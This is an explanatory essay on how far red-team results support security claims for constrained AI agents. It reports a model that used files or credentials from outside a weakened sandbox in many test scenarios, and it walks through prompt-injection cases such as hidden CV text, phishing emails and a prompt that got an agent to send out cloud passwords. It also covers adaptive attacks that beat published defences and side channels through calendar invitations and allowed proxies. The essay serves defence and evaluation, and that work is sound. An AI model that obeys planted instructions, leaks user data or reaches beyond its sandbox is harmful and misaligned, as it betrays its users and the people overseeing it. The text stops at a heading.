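# Red-Team Evidence for Constrained AI Systems and How Far It Supports Security Claims

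## Constrained AI systems and the exercises that test them

In a constrained AI system, permissions, isolation or fixed rules outside the model limit the actions the system can take. Designers build such systems so that an attacker who fools the model can still do little. Companies and researchers test these limits with red-team exercises, which are authorised attempts to break a system to learn how it fails. Some exercises produce a working attack. When an exercise produces none, developers may cite the result as evidence that the system resists exploitation. The strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the system, and on whether the exercise could have exposed a flaw.

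### How text becomes action

Many constrained AI systems are agents. An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program connects to tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line. The model receives the user's request as text and replies in text. The reply can include a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and body of a message. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

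The user's request and the contents of a stranger's email therefore reach the model in the same stream of text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the model reads in order to change what it does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. SQL injection is a similar, long-standing attack on databases, in which input typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because the model only predicts the next piece of text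 from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the user supplies the malicious instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in an email, web page or document that the model processes. Injection can only make a chatbot produce bad text, but it can make an agent leak a record or transfer money, which is why *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats injection into agents as a problem of authorisation.

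OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes one such email, which looked like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring. Among the action items, it stated that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles, and it asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. Outside researchers reported the attack in 2025. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

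Criminals now use the method too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, an earlier demonstration by researchers in which one email made Microsoft Copilot send out files. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs got an agent called Manus to run code hidden in an email. Manus warned its owner only after the code had run. That flaw no longer exists, but exposure is growing. In a survey that TechRadar quotes, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars.

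### Why designers stopped relying on refusal

The first defence was to train the model to ignore planted instructions, and models have become much better at this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark by the testing firm Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs and revises the attack against the particular defence under test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5, had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

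However, attackers can keep trying, since sending another email takes almost no effort. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 from a different test, which used coding agents. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They also cite twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When other researchers adapted their attacks to these defences, they got through most of them more than 90% of the time. Such defences reduce the number of incidents but do not limit the damage.

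Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as requests accumulated, which weakens human approval as a safeguard. In an internal red-team exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude followed them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on the environment, such as a block on outgoing traffic or on access to the password file, would have prevented this.

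OpenAI reached much the same position by comparing an agent with a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer's software caps the refunds a worker can give any one customer. David C recommends safeguards that contain no language model, and passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use.

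### The parts of a constrained system

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send them. An agent that can only read a database is safer to deploy widely than one that can change it.

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep code from reaching anything outside it. It can be, for example, a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system, or a virtual machine, which runs its own. In the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, code can change files only in its working directory and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. Passwords kept outside a sandbox cannot leak from it. Sandboxes do fail, and some models look for gaps in them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug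 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Buyers may also struggle to judge a sandbox product from its description. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly.

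The proxy usually allows traffic only to destinations on a network allowlist. Anthropic notes in its documentation that the filter in Claude Code restricts domains but does not otherwise inspect the traffic. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, had a flaw that resulted from this kind of filtering. The allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers placed a file containing hidden instructions and their own access key in the user's folder, and Claude uploaded the user's documents to their account on those servers. Anthropic now advises designers to assume that allowing a domain grants access to every function it offers.

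A policy gate is code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call according to set rules. The same call under the same rules gets the same answer, however persuasive the email that led to it. Rules can be too strict. In tests of *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, a rule that stopped attackers from redirecting payments also blocked a legitimate payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Such refusals reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. Even a sound gate leaves some attacks open. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) found in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* that the attacks that still got past their strictest gate used permitted actions with false or harmful content, such as an untrue report or a phishing link emailed to an approved recipient. Closer checking of recipients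 and file names does not stop these attacks.

### The reference monitor

The policy gate is a new use of an old idea. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, which meant that an attacker might be a legitimate user with the right to run programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed to control such users with a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

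- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked, with no path around it;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson showed that a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer, did not always invoke its check on memory access. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system did work on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

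Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still use, including least privilege. Complete mediation means checking every access, which restates Anderson's second requirement. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, as his third requires. Fail-safe defaults means refusing anything the rules do not explicitly permit, as an allowlist does.

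Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's requirements as a checklist for agents. If data can leave the system by a route the gate does not check, the gate is not always invoked. If a language model writes the gate's rules, the gate is harder to verify. Protecting each part separately may not be enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. An instruction hidden in a database still led the system to email job applicants' details to an attacker, because one agent passed the text to the next as if it were a user's request.

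Saltzer and Schroeder explained why such gaps are hard to rule out. Security is a negative requirement because the system must prevent all unauthorised use. Proving a system secure would therefore require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

### Kinds of security test

People can use several methods to check whether a system meets that requirement, and these methods differ most in what they produce.

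| Method | What happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | A program runs the same prepared attacks against each system | An attack success rate that people can compare between systems |
| Red-team exercise | Attackers pursue a goal and change their approach as they learn | A working attack, or a record of failed attempts |
| Penetration test | Testers search an agreed part of a system for an agreed time | A list of flaws, usually with their severity and suggested repairs |
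| Bug bounty | The owner pays outsiders for valid reports | Reports of flaws, with no record of searches that found nothing |
| Formal proof | Analysts derive a property from a mathematical description of the system | A theorem that holds wherever its assumptions do |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieved the goal. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its attacks are static, meaning they were fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) caution that a rate from one session may not recur in the next, and that rates for different applications are hard to compare unless the attacks suit each application.

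The unit of a red-team exercise is the campaign, which is one complete attempt by one attacker or team in which each step can build on the last. Penetration tests overlap with red-team exercises, and many firms use the names loosely. Penetration testers usually try to list the flaws within a set boundary, while a red team needs only one route to its goal and may reach it through people, as the researcher at Anthropic did with a plausible email.

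Reports from outsiders can expose problems that a system's owner never thought to test for. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code had run code before the user agreed to trust a folder. But when no reports arrive, the owner cannot tell whether outsiders found nothing or never looked.

A formal proof is the only method in the table that can cover every case at once, but it covers only what its authors wrote down. Anderson wanted a proof that the model of the system is secure and a demonstration that the system as built matches the model. Even then, the argument rested on the assumptions that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the machines, and that the hardware worked.

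### An office assistant

A company might give its office staff an AI assistant that reads each employee's email, edits their calendar and sends messages. Every outgoing message passes through a policy gate, which checks it against rules that the model cannot change. The assistant also writes and runs code, for example to turn a spreadsheet into a chart. The code runs in a container that holds no passwords and can reach the network only through a software package proxy, which lets the code download the libraries it needs.

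Suppose the employee asks the assistant to deal with the overnight email, and a stranger's message misleads the model into finding bank statements and trying to share them. OpenAI warns users about this situation. The model proposes a message to the stranger with the statements attached, but the gate blocks it because its rules do not allow that recipient. It also writes code to upload the statements to a website, which fails because the container has no route to that site. To get further, the attacker needs a mistake in the gate, the container or the proxy, or a harmful use of something the rules permit.

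The company hires skilled people to attack the assistant, and they report that no attack succeeded. Anderson considered this outcome in 1972, when the Air Force was already using "tiger teams" to attack its computers. He wrote that such teams could only reveal flaws, and that if a team failed, all anyone could state was that the system's security was "unknown". The point was hypothetical then, since every known team had succeeded. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder likewise reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all led to unauthorised access. An assistant with four tools and a small gate gives attackers far less to work with than a shared mainframe did, so a team may well fail to break it, which raises the question of what that failure shows about its security.

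## Stating the claim and listing the routes that could break it

What the team's failure shows depends on what the company claimed. "The assistant is secure" is too vague for any test to settle. If the testers trick the assistant into writing a false summary, the company can say it only meant to prevent data theft. If they use an administrator's password to steal a mailbox, it can say no assistant could withstand that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, therefore treats a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as part of the defence itself. Without one, according to the guide, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

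### The parts of a claim

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim about resisting such attacks: a model keeps 90% accuracy when the attacker knows everything about it and may change each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone can test this claim. A successful attack that changes pixels by 0.1 may matter in practice, but it does not refute the claim.

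A claim about an agent takes longer to write, because the attacker has more to work with. For the office assistant, the company might write:

> An outsider who can email employees and has read the gate's rules would need at least 40 working days of expert effort to get any of the contents of an employee's mailbox or files out of the company. This claim applies to version 2.1 of the assistant, with the rules, container and package proxy in use on 1 March. It does not cover misleading summaries, damage to calendars or attacks by employees.

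The asset is the content of mailboxes and files, and an attack succeeds only when some of it leaves the company. If the model proposes a message and the gate blocks it, that does not count as a success. Narisetty and colleagues also treat the integrity of actions, such as payments and deletions, as an asset. The company's claim does not cover that, so an attacker who wiped an employee's calendar would not refute the claim.

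Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads and knows the whole design, including the defence, but who controls neither the model's internal parameters nor the software that enforces the rules. Those limits suit a study of prompt injection, but they would leave much of the question untested for a company that wants to know whether its gate and container hold. The claim above therefore doesn't exclude attackers who control the parameters or the enforcement software.

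Effort is harder to state, and evaluators of ordinary security products have the most practice at it. Many of them use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating such products. For smartcards, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, and by the attacker's knowledge of the target and access to it. A pass applies only up to the attack potential the evaluation covers. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency, explains that one level of evaluation covers only attackers with "Basic" potential and does not consider attacks that need "Moderate" potential or more. Other evaluators fix the effort in advance. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*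 (2022) describes a European standard that defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task needs. "Forty working days of expert effort" is less precise because it doesn't specify the field of expertise, and a person who is good at writing deceptive emails may know nothing about containers.

The version and configuration matter because a new model, a changed rule or an extra permitted website makes a different system. Attacks also change. In *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015), Dusko Pavlovic wrote that every security claim has a lifetime. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) explains that this is because each claim refers to a particular system and model of the attacker, and that model may later need to be refined.

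Finally, the claim includes a list of the harms it doesn't cover, since readers will otherwise assume that it covers them. Misleading summaries are a common exclusion, including in the CaMeL paper, because a gate that checks actions cannot verify that a summary is true.

### Four claims that sound alike

After a clean result the company could make any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

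The most modest claim is that no attack succeeded in this test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of claim descriptive, because it covers only the attempts that took place. It needs a complete record of those attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, which is easy to get wrong. The paper distinguishes the criteria for success from the judge that applies them, which may be a person, a simple text search or another model. If the company's judge scans only outgoing email, it will record a failed attack even when the bank statements leave by another route.

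The company might instead claim that the success rate is below some bound, such as one attack in a thousand. This claim generalizes from the attacks in the test to a wider set of attacks, which must be specified. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the success criteria, the range of attackers' goals and how often each occurs, and the conditions under which the attackers work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the test must contain enough trials, that its inputs must represent those the system will meet in use, and that good performance must extend beyond the prompts tested. A thousand emails that reword one trick are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Real attackers also choose whatever works, so a rate measured on a fixed mixture of attacks may be a poor estimate of the rate they achieve.

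A claim that breaking the system takes more than a stated effort, like the company's claim above, avoids some of this. The evidence for it is that capable people spent that effort and failed, together with some reason to think that others would not succeed with less. Years of use without an incident are weak evidence, because perhaps nobody tried to break the system. Böhme (2024) points out in *Guarantees in Security* that a system may look secure only until somebody has an incentive to attack it. Apple's engineers kept adding strong defences to the iPhone, but there was a large market for "jailbreaks", and for several years hackers removed each new model's restrictions within a few weeks of its release.

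The strongest claim is that the design makes a class of attack impossible. Failed attacks do little to support this claim. It needs an argument from the design, a list of the assumptions in that argument, and a check that the running system satisfies them. If the container holds no passwords, for example, code that stays inside it cannot read passwords from it, and an engineer can confirm this by inspection. Larger claims leave larger gaps between the argument and the running system. Böhme recounts the history of seL4, the core of an operating system, for which researchers proved that programs could not obtain each other's information against the rules. The proof was 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets by measuring small differences in processor timing, which the proof did not cover. Böhme also describes researchers who examined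 two designs for protected computing that came with security proofs, identified nine assumptions, and found a working attack through each one.

People easily turn a modest claim into a stronger one. Narisetty and colleagues tested one policy gate with one kind of adaptive attack and wrote that "the defense held", explaining that they meant only that it held against their test. Someone who quoted only those three words on a marketing page would be making a stronger claim.

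### Why an exploit settles more than a failure to find one

A single working exploit refutes the claim that no exploit exists, but failed attacks prove it only if they cover every possibility. Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) argues that testing can be "used to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at a few tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

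People who quote Dijkstra's remark often leave out its context. He was arguing that testing cannot establish correctness while the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, so the tester should look inside and reason about its structure. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* also notes an exception, which is that testing every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. A script cannot try every email a stranger might write, but exhaustive testing is sometimes practical for a constrained system. If a gate's decision depends only on which of four tools the model calls and which of 300 recipients it names, a script can check all 1,200 combinations in moments.

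In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) drew a less familiar conclusion from the same asymmetry, that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure or that a security measure is necessary. A secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a breach may still come. To refute the claim that a system must run its code in a virtual machine to be secure, for example, someone would have to show that a system without one is secure, which is impossible. The claim that a measure is sufficient can be refuted by one breach of a system that uses it. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this did not disprove the standard advice that such passwords are unsafe.

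One result is that safeguards pile up. Dekker (2025) argues in *Uncertainty in security* that managers find controls easy to add and hard to remove, because nobody can refute the warning that removing one will make the system less secure. By Dekker's count, a widely used American security framework grew from about 400 controls in its first version to about 1,200 in its latest. Controls can also do harm. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which needs extensive privileges on the machines it protects, crashed about 8.5 million computers.

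Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not work as a condition, because whenever an attack fails, someone can say that the attacker was not motivated enough. Critics of the office assistant should meet this requirement as well as the company. If an exercise finds no problems and a critic still insists that the container is unsafe, no one can test that claim. A testable version would be "A skilled tester who can run code in the container will reach the host within ten days."

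The main objections are to a later paper, in which Herley and Paul van Oorschot extended the argument to security research as a whole. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply that philosophers of science have largely abandoned falsification as the test of good science. Biologists and sociologists make useful statements that no single observation could refute, and researchers can't learn from falsification how to make observations reliable. They also dispute that refuting evidence is always definitive. That point has some force for red-team exercises, because a reported exploit can be wrong. The judge may have misread a log, or the tester may have used access that the claim ruled out. An exploit refutes a security claim only if other people can reproduce it and it stays within the claim's stated conditions. However, the reply doesn't show that a clean result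 is proof of security, and Spring and colleagues still recommend that researchers make their claims explicit.

Böhme responds instead to the same paper's sharp division between proofs, which concern mathematical models, and evidence, which concerns real systems. He accepts that a proof gives no guarantee about the real system but thinks researchers can narrow the gap by finding an attack that the proof missed, repairing both the system and the method that failed to catch it, and repeating the process. An exploit helps them do this by showing where the method went wrong, whereas a failed attack gives them nothing to repair.

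The asymmetry applies to claims about whether an exploit exists, but not to claims about rates, as Kaur shows with a test of 520 prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. At 1%, it would misbehave about five times on average, so even a single failure favours the 0.5% rate, and a clean result favours it more strongly. When failures are much rarer than that, one failure is more informative than a clean result. A reproduced failure also proves that the system can fail, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

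### Routes across the boundary

To judge whether a test is relevant to the claim, the company needs a list of the ways an attacker could make the claim false. *Developer intro to CC* (atsec, 2024) explains that the Common Criteria assess any set of controls for sufficiency and correctness. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as described, and correct if they do work as described. Attackers can exploit a failure of either kind.

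Several routes could break the claim without any malfunction. The simplest is misuse of permitted actions, such as the false reports and phishing links that got past the strictest gate in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests. Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment on the gate they studied should be an attack that uses only authorised tools.

Errors in the rules arise because designers must turn what they want into something a program can check. Böhme notes that an attacker can satisfy the check and still defeat its purpose. For instance, designers who block a list of dangerous operations may forget one. The office assistant's gate checks outgoing messages, but many calendar services email an invitation to every guest. If the model adds an outside guest to a meeting and pastes bank details into the description, the calendar service emails those details to the guest, and the gate never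 checks them.

In some designs, a language model writes the rules. Progent, the gate that Narisetty and colleagues tested, by default lets a model update the list of permitted actions based on what the agent's tools return. An attacker can therefore plant text that describes a malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step. If the model adds that action to the list, the gate will apply the new rule correctly and let the attack through.

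Other gates base their decisions on where text came from, so wrong trust labels could break the claim. Designers usually label the user's request as trusted, but if the user pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's web page, that paragraph is then treated as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of one such system, FIDES, treats unlabeled text as trusted. This is the reverse of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

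An attack can also go through the person who approves the agent's actions. Some tasks require the agent to act on a stranger's text, for example to put a meeting from an email into the calendar. Designers often have the agent ask the user to confirm such actions. The attacker then has to persuade the user, who may be paying less attention after approving many earlier requests.

The remaining routes depend on faults in the software and hardware that isolate the sandbox. Böhme cites a systematic search through the instructions of common processors that exposed flaws in commercial hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. He also describes Zenbleed, a fault in some AMD processors that let code in a sandbox or container read data that other programs on the same machine were using.

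A side channel leaks information through something the designers did not treat as an output, such as timing in the Spectre attack. Agents can have cruder side channels. Suppose an attacker's email makes the assistant stop with an error if the employee's bank balance is above £10,000 and send its usual reply otherwise. The attacker can infer something about the balance from whether the reply arrives, and could narrow it down with a series of such emails. Every reply would pass the gate's checks. Software that tracks only the direct copying of data misses such leaks.

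Allowed network services deserve more attention than they usually get, because each one is a program that runs outside the sandbox and reads whatever the sandbox sends. If a flaw in the service lets an attacker take control of it with a malformed request, the attacker has left the sandbox without touching the isolation software. Dekker describes a case involving Citrix, whose software many organisations use to let staff work from home. In December 2019 the company disclosed a flaw that let outsiders in as well, and a month later the Dutch national cyber security centre advised organisations to switch the software off.

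A permitted service usually also has connections and permissions that the sandbox lacks, since otherwise there would be no reason to allow it. Code in the sandbox can use the service to do anything the service will do on request, as in the leak from Claude Cowork. With the office assistant's package proxy, an attacker could publish a library for the assistant's code to download and run, or publish several and learn something from which ones the code requests. If other machines in the company trust the proxy, an attacker who takes control of it gains routes to them too. Engineers who add another permitted service therefore need to examine both the service and everything it can contact.

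### The office assistant's routes

Many exercises test only prompt injection. The testers write emails, the assistant reads them, and a script checks whether any files left the company. The table shows how well such a test would cover each route in the office assistant.

| Route | How it could happen | Covered by a test confined to prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of permitted actions | The model sends a bank statement to an approved supplier whose mailbox the attacker controls | Yes, if the script counts it as a success |
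| Errors in the rules | A calendar invitation carries data to an outside guest | Partly: an injected instruction has to hit on the error |
| A model that writes the rules | Cannot happen while staff write the rules | Nothing to test unless that changes |
| Wrong trust labels | An employee pastes a stranger's text into a request | Missed |
| Allowed network services | A flaw in the package proxy gives the attacker control of it | Missed |
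| Flaws in the isolation software | Code escapes through the part of the operating system that the container shares with its host | Missed |
| Side channels | The presence or timing of a reply reveals what a mailbox contains | Missed, because no file leaves |
| People who approve actions | An employee releases a message that the gate has held back | Missed if a script stands in for the employee |

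This kind of exercise can leave both the proxy and the container untested, because the testers can reach them only through code they get the model to write. If the model ignores the malicious emails, no hostile code runs in the container, and the clean result is evidence only about the model. The company can cover these routes by letting testers run their own code in the container and send their own requests to the gate, as if they had already fooled the model.

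Even a careful list contains only the routes somebody has thought of. Böhme gives the example of a picture-cropping tool that Google added to Android in 2018. Five years later, researchers discovered that the saved file still contained the part the user had cut away, which could include a credit card number. The missing safeguard was deleting the cropped data, and its importance became clear only in hindsight. If an attacker got data out of the office assistant by a similarly unforeseen route, the company's claim would be false even though the table had no row for that route.

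## Choosing the attackers, what they know and how long they work

Weak attackers can try every route on a list and find nothing. The company that owns the office assistant has to decide who will attack it, what they will know, where they will start and how long they will work, and each decision changes what a clean result would show.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Static attacks are easy to repeat, so the company can run the same few hundred malicious emails against every version of the assistant and see whether a change has weakened it. A clean result shows that the assistant resists those emails, but it is poor evidence about an email that someone writes after studying the assistant, especially if the designers had access to the same attacks while building the defence.

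*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, a model that anyone can download. AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios, while the adaptive attacker succeeded in more than 70%. Part of the difference arose because the static attack had one try at each scenario and the adaptive attacker had hundreds.

The best-known comparison is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who attacked the twelve published defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection. Others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to make a model break its rules. For each defence the researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work, from four families:

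- gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success;
- search, in which a language model keeps altering a pool of candidate attacks and a program keeps the best;
- people, who worked by trial and error in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

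The automated attacks did far better than the near-zero rates in most of the original papers:

| How the defence works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
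| Relies on a check whose details the attacker does not know | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. It worked against AgentDojo's static attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but failed against an adaptive attack. That attack presented the malicious step as something the model had to do before it could finish the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring program. They also warn against ranking the defences by these success rates, because the benchmarks differed between defences.

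All twelve defences work on the model or on the text going in and out of it, and none is a policy gate that checks tool calls against set rules. The results are a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate from static attacks, but they don't show that a gate would fail 90% of the time. An attacker who gets past Prompt Sandwiching controls the model, but in the office assistant they would still have to get past the gate. Adaptive tests of gates such as Progent give more direct evidence of how often a gate fails.

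Some tests fall between static and adaptive. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, describes a test of web browsing in 110 environments. Anthropic took the attacks from earlier testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and applied them to newer models, including Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, but this result doesn't cover an attacker who refines attacks against Fable 5.1 itself.

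### People, programs and AI agents

On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the people in the contest succeeded every time and the search program succeeded 69% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the contest broke it, so this result doesn't show that one hired tester would beat the program. Automated attackers have also improved since 2025.

People are still better than automated attackers at deciding what to attack. Damianakis and Psounis designed their attacker, AutoPI, to vary only the wording of the planted text. The benchmark fixes where that text appears and the attacker's goal. Such a program could try thousands of emails on the office assistant without revealing that the calendar service sends messages the gate doesn't check.

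Within those limits, AutoPI is thorough. It works through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, and a language model writes one attack for each. When an attack fails, the model reads a record of the agent's actions, diagnoses the failure and writes a variant. One attempt uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other recent attackers, including their training. At that rate, the longest version of the search, 529 attempts on one scenario, uses a little over five minutes of GPU time, or about 26 cents if a GPU rents for $3 an hour.

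Testing costs more when the target is a commercial model, because the tester pays for every run. Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, on 97 scenarios instead of the 949 they used for Qwen. They left out the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attackers would have exceeded their budget.

Automated attackers also tend to repeat whatever has worked. OpenAI's trained attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Damianakis and Psounis cite another system, ASPIRE, which was tested with two kinds of search. The search that only refined its successes had a higher success rate than the one that explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities instead of 81. In another test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive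 attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. Testers who report a clean result should therefore list the techniques they tried as well as the number of attempts.

AI coding agents can attack the gate or the package proxy by reading its code and looking for bugs, rather than by writing deceptive emails. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. Finding new flaws may be harder, but a Mozilla engineer said that the model found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as its predecessor in scans of Firefox. One security firm found that other leading models had all missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, which is a reason to use more than one model.

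"An AI agent attacked the system" is too vague to be useful, because agents differ widely in skill. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), an early version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, while Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. Anthropic ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off. The public versions block penetration testing, so testers without special access could mistake refusals for failed attacks.

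### What the attackers know

Attackers can differ in how much they know about the model and the defence around it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model: attackers can see everything inside it, only its outputs and the probabilities it assigned to them, or only the text it produces.

Keeping the details of the MELON defence secret stopped some attacks, but not many. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction, and MELON flags it. A search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method. When the attacker had the full details, the search soon found instructions that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

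Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, because designs leak and patient attackers can learn a good deal by experiment. If fully informed testers fail to break the system, that result also covers outsiders of similar skill who know less. Testers who know nothing about the design imitate an opportunistic attack more realistically, but they may spend most of their paid time learning what the company could have told them in an afternoon. The claim about the office assistant concerns an outsider who has read the gate's rules, so its testers need at least those rules. If they also get the gate's source code and find an exploit that depends on knowing it, the company should fix the flaw, but the exploit may fall outside the claim.

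An attacker's knowledge also includes the feedback it gets on its attempts. After every attempt, AutoPI receives the outcome and a record of which tools the agent called. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, their search program received each detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails the office assistant might see a reply or nothing. Success rates measured with detailed feedback are therefore a poor forecast of what strangers will achieve, but if no attack succeeds even with that feedback, the result is stronger evidence of security.

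### Where the attack starts

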